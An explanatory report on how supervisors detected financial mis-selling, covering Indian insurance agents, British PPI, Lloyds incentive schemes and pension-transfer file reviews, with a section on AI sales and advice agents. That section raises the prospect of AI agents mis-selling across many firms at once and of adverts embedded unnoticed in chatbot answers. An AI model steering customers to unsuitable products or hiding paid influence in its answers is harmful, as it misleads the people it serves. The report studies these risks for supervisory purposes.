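# How supervisors detected systematic mis-selling, and which of their methods would work on AI sales and advice agents

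## Mis-selling, sales incentives and the evidence a supervisor can use

Mis-selling means selling by misleading customers or by recommending products that do not suit them. Conduct supervisors are public bodies that check how firms treat their customers. Britain's was the Financial Services Authority (FSA) until 2013 and is now the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Australia's is the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), an audit of Britain's system of regulation and redress, uses the FSA's definition of mis-selling: "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers". This definition is broad enough to cover a sale in which everything the seller said was true but the product was wrong for the buyer. It is also vague, and some larger firms told the auditors they worried that a supervisor might later judge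 past sales by a standard nobody had spelled out at the time.

An adviser can make a bad sale by misjudging one client's needs, but mis-selling becomes systematic when a shared cause, such as a pay scheme, a script or the design of a computer system, repeats the failure across many customers. The largest British example, payment protection insurance, cost firms £22.2 billion in compensation to more than 12 million people between April 2011 and November 2015. Mis-selling can also be systematic when no single product has enough unsuitable sales to stand out, because one bonus scheme can push staff into unsuitable sales of a dozen different products.

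A supervisor who suspects that sales incentives are causing mis-selling can examine them before anyone complains. Between September 2010 and September 2011, the British supervisor examined 22 firms and found that 20 had incentive schemes with features that raised the risk of mis-selling, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2013). One such feature is pay that consists entirely of a share of commission or fees. A risky incentive scheme does not prove that anyone mis-sold, so the supervisor still needs evidence about the sales.

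### Why customers rarely notice

Economists call financial advice a credence good because the buyer cannot easily judge its quality even after using it. A man who buys life insurance at 35 and is alive at 60 has never tested the cover. Luck makes quality even harder to judge, since a sound investment can lose money and a reckless one can make money.

A quoted rate of return can also hide the loss. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, describe an Indian policy that combines insurance with saving. From its sixth year, the policy has a guaranteed value of 625,000 rupees and earns a 4% annual bonus that does not compound. The bonus adds 25,000 rupees a year, or 500,000 over twenty years, whereas compound growth at 4% would have added 744,452. A customer comparing the policy with a savings account sees the same 4% for both, and would notice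 the shortfall only at maturity, and only by calculating it.

Many customers who do suspect mis-selling don't complain. According to the National Audit Office, the ombudsman, a free body that decides individual disputes between customers and firms, found that people often drop a complaint because they expect it to achieve nothing or to be too stressful. Other customers never learn that they have a claim.

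### What commission does to a recommendation

In an example from the same Indian market, a 35-year-old man wants 500,000 rupees of life cover. A term policy pays out only if he dies during the period it covers. An endowment policy, which is similar to whole life insurance, also builds up savings and pays out at the end. The premiums below are those of the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation of India. The commission rates are the maximum rates at a different seller, a partnership between Punjab National Bank and the insurer MetLife, so the rupee amounts illustrate the incentive rather than record what any agent earned.

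| | Term policy | Endowment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | Rs 2,767 | Rs 25,186 |
| First-year commission rate | 25% | 35% |
| First-year commission | Rs 692 | Rs 8,815 |
| Second-year commission rate | 5% | 7.5% |
| Second-year commission | Rs 138 | Rs 1,889 |

The endowment earns the seller almost thirteen times as much as the term policy in the first year. Even with a customer who would certainly buy the term policy, the seller earns more on average by pitching the endowment if that pitch succeeds more than about 8% of the time. Equal commission rates would not fix this. At 25% on both products, the endowment would still pay about nine times as much because its premium is much larger.

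The customer, however, is better off with the term policy. Anagol and colleagues calculate that if he buys it and puts the difference in premiums into government savings certificates at 8%, he has 1,321,686 rupees after 25 years, compared with 878,000 from the endowment. If he dies at 45, his family receives 824,774 rupees instead of 672,500. The best argument for the endowment is that it forces people to save who otherwise would not. The economists accept that some buyers may want this, but point out that other Indian savings products impose similar discipline and pay better returns.

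### Testers among India's insurance agents

To see what commission-paid agents recommend, the economists hired and trained people to pose as customers. In the main experiment, these testers made 557 visits to 304 agents. They memorised their scripts, filled in a form straight after each meeting and did not know which hypotheses they were testing. The economists also paid an insurance agent to receive the testers and check, without their knowledge, whether they kept to the script, and the agent reported that they did.

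Three details of the script varied at random. Half the testers asked for affordable protection for their families, which made term insurance the suitable product. The other half said they wanted to save and lacked the discipline to do it alone, which made whole life insurance defensible. Each tester also claimed to have heard good things about either term or whole life insurance from a friend or a rival agent.

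Agents advised 5% of the testers who needed term insurance to buy only term insurance, and 74% to buy only whole life. In a pilot of 60 visits, 9% of recommendations had been correct. Some agents made false claims, such as that term insurance was only for government employees. One offered a whole life policy and called it term insurance.

The agents followed customers' beliefs about as closely as their needs. Testers who asked for low-cost protection were 12 percentage points more likely to get advice that included a term policy, and saying they had heard term insurance was good raised the chance by 10 points. The agents mostly added the term policy to the expensive whole life policy instead of replacing it. Competition helped in one situation, when a tester needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life. Mentioning a rival agent instead of a friend then raised the share of recommendations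 that included term insurance from 9% to 19%.

A change in the law allowed a further test by requiring agents, from 1 July 2010, to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which invest the savings part in shares. In 257 separate visits around that date, the share of agents recommending a unit-linked policy fell from 83% to 56%. Whole life recommendations rose from 15% to 43%, and term insurance stayed at 1%. The agents had moved to another high-commission product that the disclosure rule did not cover. These figures need some caution because more of the later visits were to agents of state-owned insurers, who favoured whole life anyway. After adjusting for this and other differences, Anagol and colleagues estimated that unit-linked recommendations fell by 19 percentage points.

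The experiment did not vary the agents' pay, so it cannot isolate the effect of commission. Some agents may have believed their own advice, since new agents were taught in their official study guide that no other product could replicate whole life insurance. Agents also went along with a customer's mistaken preference when correcting it would have earned them more, presumably because contradicting a customer risks losing the sale. A mixture of commission, ignorance and eagerness to close the sale fits the results better than commission alone. Customers end up with the wrong policy whatever the cause, but a supervisor needs to know the cause to stop the practice.

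### Seven kinds of evidence

Complaints are easy for a supervisor to collect and include names and products, but they are a poor guide to current mis-selling. Mis-selling accounted for 25% of complaints to British financial firms in 2010 and 59% in 2014, yet the National Audit Office could not tell from these figures whether selling had got worse. People may complain about sales made years earlier, and publicity about compensation prompts more of them to do so. The uphold rate, the share of complaints decided in the customer's favour, shows how often people who complained had a case, but not how many customers who never complained also had one. For mis-selling disputes that reached the British ombudsman from April 2013, the rate was 62%.

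Staff reports are employees' accounts of targets, pressure and what colleagues tell customers. They can expose the cause of mis-selling before any customer suspects it. But an employee usually sees only one branch or team, so even an accurate report is weak evidence of how widespread the mis-selling is.

In a file review, graders use the firm's records to mark past sales against a fixed list of questions. If the sales are a random sample, the review gives a rate of unsuitable sales. But the seller writes the file, so it may leave out bad advice. One of the Indian agents told a woman that term insurance is not for women, and an agent is unlikely to record a remark like that.

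Where recordings of sales conversations exist, a reviewer can hear whether the seller pressured the customer, made a false claim or left out a warning. Listening to them is slow, and they cannot show whether the customer later got any use out of the product.

In mystery shopping, testers pose as customers and record what the seller says. CGAP, an organisation that works on access to finance, recommends that supervisors use it to learn how firms respond to particular kinds of customer. Because the supervisor writes the customer's story, it can decide in advance what advice would be right, though people can dispute that decision. A study for the European Commission, with 1,200 visits in 27 countries, rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues object that the study counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky, which standard investment theory does not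 support.

Price and transaction data record what each customer bought, when, and at what price. They can cover all of a firm's customers and reveal patterns that no single buyer could see, such as similar borrowers paying different rates. They don't record what the seller said or what the customer wanted.

Outcome data are figures on what happened after the sale, such as cancellations, rejected claims or unused accounts. The Deccan Chronicle reports that retention in Indian life insurance falls from 67–70% at 13 months to 45–49% at 61 months. Losses on this scale suggest that many people bought policies they did not want or could not afford. But people also stop paying when they lose a job, and a supervisor has to wait five years after the sale to measure five-year retention.

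### Finding a problem, measuring it and identifying the people harmed

Evidence that reveals mis-selling may be useless for compensating customers. The Indian experiment measured how often mis-selling occurred in its test visits, but the testers were not real buyers, so it identified no one who had suffered a loss. CGAP likewise distinguishes tools that supervisors commonly use to discover problems, such as social media analysis, from tools for understanding known problems, such as thematic reviews, though it notes that many tools serve several purposes.

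Suppose a firm has made 100,000 sales and a supervisor grades a random sample of 400 files. If 120 of them are unsuitable, the estimate for the whole firm is 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to justify action, but it implies roughly 30,000 harmed customers, and the supervisor has identified only 120 of them. To find the rest, someone has to review the remaining sales, or the firm has to write to all its customers and rely on those affected to reply.

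British law gives the FCA two powers for work on this scale. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can require a skilled person review, a report on a firm by an outside expert at the firm's expense. The review can establish what went wrong and how widely, but does not by itself compensate customers. Under section 404 of the same Act, the FCA can set up a consumer redress scheme, whose rules require a group of firms to review their past sales and compensate the customers they harmed. Redress means putting customers in the position they would have been in without the mis-selling, usually with money. The ombudsman has the same aim but works case by case, for people who complain. In 2016 the National Audit Office found that the FCA had never formally evaluated which route to redress worked best.

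### AI systems that sell and advise

An AI sales or advice agent is a system built on a language model that recommends, sells or arranges products in conversation with customers. Several reached the market in 2026. In July, Visa introduced an assistant that gives conversational advice inside banks' apps and draws on data from 257 billion transactions a year (Adams, *Visa debuts AI-based financial advice*, 2026). In November, the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple launched Penny, which advises clients on matters such as retirement contributions and prepares transfers and trades, each of which the client must confirm (BNN Bloomberg, *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades*, 2026).

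General-purpose chatbots are also being used to sell. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveyed the main ones as of May. Perplexity let American users buy products directly through it and said that advertisers could not pay to appear among related products. OpenAI was testing labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers for some users and said the adverts did not influence the answers. Qiu and Mei found no major system that openly sold places inside the generated text. In experiments they review, users often failed to notice adverts placed there.

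When human sellers mis-sell for a shared reason, the cause is usually one firm's pay scheme or script. With AI agents, a shared cause could affect many firms, because they may rely on the same few models. The Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, raises this possibility, and the law firm A&O Shearman summarises the concern as a shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes guidance in which the FCA told regulated firms in November that they and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the AI system or bought it from a supplier.

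## Payment protection insurance in Britain: what complaints showed, and how late

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if the borrower falls ill, loses a job or otherwise loses income. British banks sold it with loans, mortgages and credit cards, and so did furniture shops and car finance companies. It can be a sensible purchase, but the policies had so many exclusions that some buyers could never have claimed. *Protection racket* (Tutton and Hopwood Road, 2005), a report for the advice charity Citizens Advice, describes a widow in Lincolnshire who was living on state benefits. Her bank lent her £14,500 and insisted that she take out PPI, although she could not have claimed on it while receiving those benefits. The insurance raised her debt to £16,500.

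Lenders often charged for the whole policy at the start and added this single premium to the loan, so the borrower paid interest on it. One borrower in the same report had a PPI premium of £5,133 on an £11,000 loan, or 47% of the loan. On credit cards, the premium was a monthly percentage of the balance, which looked small. The cheapest of six card policies cost 72p a month for every £100 owed. If the customer lost their job, this policy paid off 3% of the balance each month for a year. But a card for riskier borrowers might charge 2.2% a month in interest, and the customer still had to pay the premium during the claim, so the debt grew almost as fast as the insurer paid it down. Tutton and Hopwood Road calculated that a £1,000 debt would still be £988 after the insurer had paid out for twelve months.

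Two estimates in the report put premiums at about three times the cost of providing the cover. Credit Suisse analysts, quoted in The Independent's *OFT starts payment protection inquiry*, thought PPI brought in more than 10% of gross profits at Barclays, Lloyds TSB, Alliance & Leicester and Northern Rock. Lenders passed some of this incentive on to their staff. *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Thomas, 2016), a review for the ombudsman's board by a former Information Commissioner, cites evidence that some employees earned six times as much commission on a loan with PPI as on one without. Bank executives' testimony to Parliament suggested that the industry relied on PPI income to keep loan rates artificially low. A lender that sold PPI honestly would presumably have had to charge more for its loans than its rivals.

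### Warnings from 1995 to 2011

Citizens Advice first published evidence of PPI mis-selling in 1995. In 1997 the Insurance Ombudsman Bureau, a predecessor of the Financial Ombudsman Service, received 446 complaints about PPI and warned that insurers were refusing claims because of exclusions that nobody had made clear to customers. The consumer magazine *Which?* made the same point in 1998, and the new Financial Ombudsman Service raised concerns in 2001.

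None of these bodies supervised the sellers. The FSA took over regulation of general insurance sales only in January 2005, and Thomas reports that firms had sold two-thirds of all PPI policies by that year. The FCA later put total sales between 1990 and 2010 at 45 million policies, so firms sold about 30 million of them before or during the FSA's first year as regulator of these sales.

On 13 September 2005, the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about payment protection insurance to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's consumer and competition authority (Citizens Advice, *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal*, 2015). A super-complaint is a consumer body's formal complaint about a whole market, and the OFT had 90 days to respond. It announced a market study shortly before the deadline (CMS Law-Now, *OFT announces market study into payment protection insurance*,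 2005).

The super-complaint relied on 564 cases from 269 local advice offices. With some 20 million policies live, so few cases could not show how common mis-selling was, especially as the charity's clients were poorer and less healthy than most borrowers. The industry said 85% of PPI claims succeeded, but in a survey of the charity's debt clients, 85% of claims had failed. Both figures could be right, because they describe different people. Neither includes policyholders who never claimed because their policy did not cover what had happened to them.

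Tutton and Hopwood Road partly dealt with this problem by comparing 350 enquiries about PPI with 653 about vehicle insurance, all from the same 73 offices over the same three months. The people asking about PPI were twice as likely to have had a claim refused. The two groups may still have differed, but poverty alone is a less convincing explanation because both had sought help from the charity.

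By the summer of 2005 the FSA was already visiting firms and sending out mystery shoppers, and it published the results in November. According to CMS's summary, *FSA update on payment protection insurance*, the FSA found that sales of regular-premium policies with ordinary mortgages were generally compliant, but that customers in some other parts of the market risked buying cover on which they could not claim. The FSA wrote to chief executives, issued the first fines in 2006, and eventually took action against 24 firms.

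Sales continued, and in September 2008 the FSA published the results of another round of mystery shopping, which covered loans sold face to face in branches. Very few customers heard that the premium would be added to the loan and attract interest, and only half said that staff had told them about the main exclusions, according to Life Insurance International. In January 2009 the Competition Commission, which investigated markets that the OFT referred to it, recommended a ban on selling PPI at the same time as the credit. In May 2009 the FSA asked firms to stop selling single-premium policies.

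By then the main dispute was over compensation. In August 2010 the FSA set out how firms had to assess PPI complaints. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, took the FSA to court, arguing that it was applying new standards to old sales. The High Court ruled against the banks in April 2011, and they dropped the case in May. The ombudsman could not work on most PPI cases during the litigation.

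Thomas's figures for new cases at the ombudsman can be set beside these events:

| Year to March | New PPI cases | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,832 | First fines; OFT reports on the market |
| 2008 | 10,675 | |
| 2009 | 31,066 | FSA publishes mystery shopping; Competition Commission recommends a ban |
| 2010 | 49,196 | FSA asks firms to stop selling single-premium PPI |
| 2011 | 104,597 | FSA sets complaint standards; banks go to court |
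| 2012 | 157,716 | Banks lose and drop the case |
| 2013 | 378,699 | |
| 2014 | 399,939 | |
| 2015 | 204,943 | |

Complaints peaked about four years after the FSA told firms to stop selling the worst version of the product. Mystery shoppers had found bad selling in 2005, two years before complaints to the ombudsman began to climb steeply. Late complaints therefore only partly explain the slow response. The FSA had better evidence early but acted on it too gently, and it later accepted that "stronger action sooner could have limited the growth" of the problem.

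### Reading complaints as a signal

The number of complaints, the simplest measure, was too low in the year to March 2007 to reveal mis-selling on a national scale. The ombudsman received fewer than three PPI cases for every 10,000 new policies that year, based on the industry's estimate of about seven million annual sales.

The uphold rate was far more revealing. The ombudsman found for the customer in 89% of PPI cases in 2009 and 62% in 2014–15, when the rate for all other complaints was a little over a third. If an ombudsman upholds nearly nine in ten complaints about a product, something is wrong with how firms sell it or how they answer complaints, even if few people complain.

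Those two explanations are hard to separate. Customers must complain to the firm first, so the ombudsman sees only the cases that the firm rejected or failed to settle. If a bank compensates everyone with a good case, only weak cases reach the ombudsman and the bank's uphold rate is low, however badly it sold. Another bank that sold no worse but rejects every complaint will have a high rate. Thomas adds that the rate depends on the order in which the ombudsman works through its backlog, and that it can jump when a bank settles thousands of cases at once. A sudden rise is a worrying sign in general casework, but in PPI it could mean that a bank was finally compensating customers.

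Since autumn 2009 the ombudsman has published complaint numbers and uphold rates for individual businesses every six months, but comparing firms also requires sales figures. Suppose one bank has 200 complaints from 100,000 policies and another has 300 from 500,000. The first bank has fewer complaints, but its customers complain more than three times as often. If both banks sell the same product to similar people, the difference probably lies in their scripts, their pay schemes or their handling of complaints, so a supervisor can start by examining those at the first bank.

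Root-cause analysis means tracing a single complaint to its cause and finding out who else that cause affected. Suppose a customer complains that the seller never mentioned that PPI was optional, and the firm finds that its telephone script left this out for three years. Everyone who bought through that script may also have been mis-sold. The firm can find them in its sales records and write to them, so that even people who never suspected a problem or complained can be compensated.

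Under its published approach, the ombudsman would probably uphold most complaints about sales made through a firm's standardised process if that process had been inadequate. Staff kept a dossier on each large firm's products, scripts and past penalties. From 2012 they also used a software tool called Navigator, which took the facts of a case and suggested a decision for the adjudicator to accept, change or reject.

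Thomas considered whether the ombudsman could have decided cases in batches and concluded that it could not have done so fairly, because each decision depended on some eighteen facts, including the sales channel, the customer's health and job, and whether the seller applied pressure. This is a good argument against deciding a dispute without examining it, but a weaker one against root-cause analysis, because a firm needs much less certainty to send a customer a letter than an ombudsman needs to make a binding decision. Batches did work in some cases, where firms agreed with the ombudsman on a lead case and then treated a defined group of others the same way.

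### What the complaint figures missed

The National Audit Office found that the FCA's data on complaints to firms did not record when the disputed sale took place. This was a serious gap because complaints could surge years after the sales. Firms received around 50,000 PPI complaints a month in the first four months of 2011. The figure tripled once the banks had dropped their court case, and it passed 600,000 in May 2012. The large-scale selling of PPI had ended by about 2009, and complaints rose because customers had learned that they could get money back.

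If firms had reported the date of sale, a supervisor could have sorted complaints by the year the customer bought the policy and seen whether recent sales were any better. The ombudsman's adjudicators considered the date of each transaction, so the information existed for individual cases, but it was missing from the figures the supervisor collected from firms. FCA supervisors also told the auditors that the information they routinely requested from firms did not help them identify mis-selling. For complaints about AI agents, the version of the system would matter as much as the date of sale.

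The customers who complained were also unrepresentative. By August 2014 firms had received 13 million complaints about an estimated 45 million policies, and a million cases had reached the ombudsman. In the ombudsman's research, about 30 of every 100 people who complain to a financial firm are unhappy with the reply. Of those 30, ten go to the ombudsman and 15 do nothing more. In 2014–15 only 24% of people surveyed could name the ombudsman without prompting. The ombudsman aimed some of its publicity at groups less likely to complain, such as younger people.

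The hardest victims to reach were those who did not know they had PPI, and Thomas reports that there were many such customers. The ombudsman received so many disputes about whether a policy had existed that it set up a team of more than 100 people to handle them. At times, it found that up to a fifth of these cases involved a customer who had bought PPI. The other cases presumably include honest mistakes, speculative claims and some sales for which no record survived.

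Claims management companies, by contrast, increased the number of complaints. They pursue a complaint on a customer's behalf, usually for a share of the compensation, and many found their customers through cold calls and mass text messages. In 2014–15 they brought 79% of PPI cases to the ombudsman. Some did little investigation. One company sent in 2,000 cases a week until it had 30,000 open, then withdrew half of them after the ombudsman's staff explained to its managers how they decided cases. Treating those 30,000 cases as evidence of mis-selling would have misled a supervisor, because their number reflected the company's marketing.

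But the claims companies also reached people whom nobody else had. Citizens Advice's *The claims pests* (2012), which is otherwise hostile to them, cites *Which?* research in which 37% of people who had used one said they would not have known they could complain without its call or letter. Some of the extra complaints were therefore noise and some came from customers who would otherwise have stayed silent, but the totals alone cannot show how many were of each kind.

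### Looking at pay instead of waiting for complaints

In September 2012 the FSA published its review of 22 firms' incentive schemes, described above. The review had found risky schemes, and most of the firms had no effective way of controlling the risk. The FSA's final guidance, *Risks to customers from financial incentives*, followed in January 2013. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, responding to the draft in *GC12/11 Risks to consumers from financial incentives* (2012), welcomed the guidance but warned the FSA against using it as a substitute for swift supervision. The panel had reason to worry, because the FSA had been publishing warnings about sales incentives since 2005.

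One of the reviewed firms later faced enforcement action. In December 2013 the FCA fined two banks in Lloyds Banking Group £28 million over the pay of branch advisers who sold investments and protection policies such as life and critical illness cover. Although the case did not concern PPI, it shows in unusual detail how a pay scheme can push thousands of sales in one direction.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) describes how Lloyds TSB paid its advisers. The bank put them in six salary tiers, each with its own sales target. From January 2011, it could demote an adviser who spent nine months below 90% of target. For someone in the middle of the scale, falling one tier cut basic pay from £33,706 to £25,927, and falling two cut it to about £18,200. Under what Lloyds TSB called the "champagne bonus", advisers could earn 35% of a month's salary as soon as they reached the target. They could check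 their sales daily, so they knew how much one more policy would be worth. One adviser sold policies to himself, his wife and a colleague to avoid demotion.

The banks earned an average of £600 in commission on a protection policy and £60 on a regular-premium investment plan. At the group's Halifax and Bank of Scotland branches, an average protection sale also earned an adviser about twice as many points as an average investment sale. From January 2010 to March 2012, the period the FCA examined, protection sales at Lloyds TSB rose by 65% and investment sales fell by 54%. Pay was one cause, but demand for investments had also dropped after the financial crisis, and the group believed that many of its customers had too little cover.

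The banks selected sales to check at random or by customer or product. They did not concentrate on advisers with the strongest reason to mis-sell, such as those close to demotion. Advisers who failed checks could still receive bonuses. At Lloyds TSB, 71% of advisers received at least one monthly bonus although the bank had found a high proportion of their checked sales unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. However, the bank checked so few files per adviser that a single bad one could count as a high proportion. A firmer figure, from the FCA's announcement of the fine, is that 229 Lloyds TSB advisers received a bonus when all of their assessed sales had been found unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. Local managers might have intervened, but their own bonuses were based on their teams' results.

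After the review, the banks began to re-examine the sales of their 420 highest-risk advisers, about 12% of the total. In early results, 54% of files were graded potentially unsuitable. After staff had tried to contact the customers, the projected share of reviewed files with actually unsuitable sales was 14%. Some files had probably left out facts that justified the advice, and some customers may not have replied. The gap is a reason to distrust a rate based on paperwork alone. Both rates cover only the highest-risk advisers, not the whole sales force.

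Few of these customers would have alerted a supervisor to the problem by complaining. The FCA noted that share prices had risen since 2010, so people with unsuitable investments might have lost little or nothing, and people whose investments have risen rarely ask whether they were too risky. The FCA also said that the incentives review uncovered many of the failings, which would have continued for longer without it. Lloyds began to change its pay scheme in October 2011, before the results were published and more than two years before the fine.

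### A bank that assumed its own sales were sound

A complaint system works only if the firm investigates honestly, because the firm is the first to decide each complaint. In March 2012 Lloyds gave its PPI complaint handlers an "Overriding Principle" that they should assume the bank's sales processes had been compliant and robust unless told otherwise. Lloyds knew of failings in those processes but did not tell the handlers.

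Root-cause analysis should have led Lloyds to use its evidence of a shared fault in support of many customers' complaints. Instead, its staff used a supposedly sound process as a reason to disbelieve them. Some handlers dismissed customers' accounts of the sale, and in some cases nobody asked the customer for one. Lloyds told some people that it had "fully investigated" their complaints when it had not. According to the FCA's *Lloyds Banking Group fined £117m for failing to handle PPI complaints fairly*, between March 2012 and May 2013 the bank assessed complaints about more than 2.3 million policies and rejected 37% of them, or roughly 850,000. Some of those rejections were justified. The £117m fine, in June 2015, was the largest the FCA had imposed for the treatment of retail customers. Lloyds maintained that the failure was not deliberate.

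The share of complaints that Lloyds upheld fell substantially between March and October 2012, which prompted the FSA to investigate. Uphold rates had been a slow and ambiguous guide to how banks sold PPI, because the sales were years old, but they revealed much more quickly and clearly how a bank was currently handling complaints. A sudden change at one firm is hard to explain innocently when the product and the kind of customer are the same.

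Lloyds agreed to either review about 1.2 million complaints again or uphold them without another review, and set aside £710 million for the customers affected. These customers did not need to do anything to be included, and an independent skilled person oversaw the work. But only people who had already complained could benefit.

### The cost of making customers claim

Redress for PPI is complicated to calculate. For a credit card, the firm rebuilds the account month by month, keeping the customer's actual payments but removing the premiums, the interest on them and any charges they caused. Whenever the rebuilt account is in credit, the firm normally adds simple interest of 8% a year on that balance. Firms explained these calculations so poorly that the ombudsman received more than 45,000 complaints about them alone between 2011 and early 2016.

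By November 2015 firms had paid £22.2 billion, at most about £1,850 for each of the 12 million or so customers, and they had more to pay. Thomas reports that the five largest banking groups had by then paid or set aside £26.7 billion, and that some estimates for the whole industry exceeded £30 billion.

Claims companies took part of the compensation as fees. The National Audit Office estimated how much by multiplying each year's compensation by the share of cases that came through the companies and by their typical fee. For 2014–15, the estimate was just over £1 billion (£4.59 billion × 79% × 28%). For the whole period, it was £3.8 billion to £5 billion, assuming fees of 25% to 33%.

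That range is probably too high. The calculation assumes that people used claims companies as often for a first complaint to the bank as they did at the ombudsman. Survey evidence suggests that only 31% of first complaints came through a company, which would lower the auditors' estimate to between £2.2 billion and £3 billion. The companies' regulator estimated about £3.5 billion. But Thomas notes that the regulator's annual reports show total revenue of only £2.17 billion from all financial claims in the six years to 2014–15. Even the lowest of these figures is a large sum, given that people could complain for free without a company.

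A claims company's fee could cancel the benefit of compensation for a customer. A woman in London owed her bank money on two loans, each with PPI. A claims company won both her cases, and the compensation immediately went towards the loans. The company then demanded 39% of it, about £138 in all, which she did not have. Citizens Advice also met people who had paid fees in advance to reclaim PPI they had never bought.

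Complaints also took a long time to resolve. The ombudsman's average number of staff rose from 1,178 in 2011 to 3,511 in 2015, but 39,000 PPI cases had been open for more than two years as of November 2015. In the part of 2015–16 that the National Audit Office examined, the median PPI case took 448 days, compared with 83 for other products.

Many customers received nothing because they never complained. By November 2015 firms had dealt with 16.5 million complaints and upheld 75% of them. That rate may not hold for the rest of the 45 million policies, but if firms had mis-sold even one in four of those, about seven million mis-sold policies would have gone uncompensated.

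In 2008 the ombudsman wrote to the FSA asking for a way of compensating customers that did not rely on complaints, but nothing came of it. Thomas doubts that a scheme run by the supervisor would have done better, because PPI sales varied so much. The National Audit Office points out that the ombudsman's workload would have been much smaller if the FSA had agreed redress arrangements with the firms. Thomas is right that someone would still have had to assess millions of varied sales. But the banks held the sales records, and under a scheme they would have had to find the customers. The British motor finance scheme, set up years later, does not depend on complaints.

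## British pension transfers: grading advice from the file

British supervisors have twice used file reviews, which do not depend on complaints, to examine advice to give up a workplace pension.

The transfers were out of defined benefit pensions, which pay a guaranteed income for life based on salary and length of service. In an example from the FCA's *Training on the Defined Benefits Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)*, a member retires on a final salary of £35,000 after 23 years in a scheme that gives a sixtieth of salary for each year. The pension is £13,417 a year, and the employer bears the investment risk. A member who transfers out gives this up for a pot of money in a personal pension, which may grow, shrink or run out. This is a bad exchange for most people, though it can suit someone who is seriously ill or has plenty of other income. Since 2007, British rules have presumed a transfer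 unsuitable unless the adviser can clearly show otherwise.

### The 735 files of 1993

Between 1988 and 1994, salespeople persuaded many people to leave their employers' pension schemes for personal pensions. The Securities and Investments Board (SIB), then Britain's senior financial regulator, found that many firms it supervised directly were breaking the rules on transfers. It commissioned the accountants KPMG to check firms supervised by three other regulators. A minister told Parliament that the study covered 61 firms, chosen as representative of those selling personal pensions (Hansard, 1994).

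KPMG read 735 client files. Only 9% of the transfers seemed to have gone through satisfactorily and 37% showed evidence of suspect advice, according to The Independent's *Nine in ten pension deals 'suspect'*. Poor records probably explain most of the other 54%, since in 83% of all transfers the salesperson had not gathered enough information about the customer.

KPMG interviewed neither customers nor advisers, and it warned that bad records did not necessarily mean bad advice. But newspapers reported that up to nine in ten investors might have lost money, while Godfrey Jillings, who ran the regulator for independent advisers, told The Independent he had a "gut feeling" that as few as 3% of the 500,000 people affected would need compensation. KPMG's review could not show who was right, because it measured whether firms had followed the rules, not whether customers were worse off. According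 to Hansard, SIB itself said it remained to be seen how far the missing material indicated unsuitable advice.

In October 1994 SIB reported that firms might have mis-sold private pensions to as many as 1.5 million people, and it told every regulator to start a review, which meant going through the cases one by one. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against the FCA, puts the eventual total at 1.6 million mis-sold pensions, at least £11.5 billion in compensation and another £2 billion in administration. That is about £7,200 in compensation and £1,250 in administration per case. The 1.6 million exceeds the 500,000 transfers, presumably because regulators also looked at people who had opted out of employers' schemes. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Jillings's 3%.

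### Steelworkers, and advisers who earned nothing if they stayed

In 2015 a change in the law gave people over 55 freer access to their pension savings. Members of defined benefit schemes could use this freedom only by transferring out, and those with pensions worth more than £30,000 had to take regulated advice first.

Two years later Tata Steel UK, in financial difficulty, separated from the British Steel Pension Scheme, which had about 130,000 members. Members had until 22 December 2017 to choose between a new scheme with smaller future increases and the Pension Protection Fund, a safety net that typically pays somewhat reduced pensions. About 44,000 who had not started drawing their pensions could instead transfer out if they sent in their paperwork by 16 February 2018. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) reports that 7,834 did so,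 taking £2.8 billion with them. The average transfer value was £365,000.

Most of their advisers worked under contingent charging, earning a fee only if the transfer went ahead. At a 2% fee, for example, an adviser would earn £7,300 for recommending an average transfer, but nothing for doing the same work and telling the member to stay. The Indian insurance agents could earn a small commission on the suitable policy, but for these pension members the suitable advice was usually not to buy anything.

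The FCA estimates that 79% of members who took advice transferred. This does not prove that the fee swayed the advisers, because people who seek transfer advice may already want to leave. The figures for the whole British market are also inconclusive. The FCA banned contingent charging in October 2020, with limited exceptions. Advisers recommended a transfer to 58% of the people they advised in the year before the ban and 63% in the year after, but the number of people advised fell from 53,475 to 32,134. Perhaps people with weak cases for transferring were unwilling to pay an adviser who might tell them to stay, in which case the ban reduced transfers without making advisers more cautious.

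The FCA banned contingent charging about three years after the British Steel transfers. According to the National Audit Office, the FCA had struggled to find definitive evidence of its effects. The FCA (2026) adds that it first had to consult and weigh costs against benefits, and that a sudden ban might have left some people unable to get advice. Charging a fee regardless of the recommendation does exclude people who cannot pay up front. Still, supervisors could see the conflict of interest from the fee agreement, without reading the advice files.

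### How a reviewer grades a file

The current method uses a spreadsheet called the Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT). The FCA's rulebook includes a version for British Steel, with its own instructions in *CONRED 4 Annex 21 BSPS DBAAT and BSPS Redress Calculator Instructions*. In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old steelworker has few savings and could expect £13,400 a year from the scheme, and the file gives "flexibility and control" as the reason for transferring.

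The reviewer starts with the facts the adviser collected. The spreadsheet has nine areas: the customer's basic details, objectives, attitude to risk, financial knowledge, spending, income and assets, the existing pension, the proposed new one, and the adviser's comparison of the two. For each area, the reviewer records what the file contains and marks yes or no for whether the firm obtained the necessary information.

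An important figure in the comparison is the critical yield, the annual return the new investments must earn to match the pension the customer is giving up. If the critical yield is 7% and a cautious investor can realistically expect 4%, the adviser's own analysis does not support a transfer.

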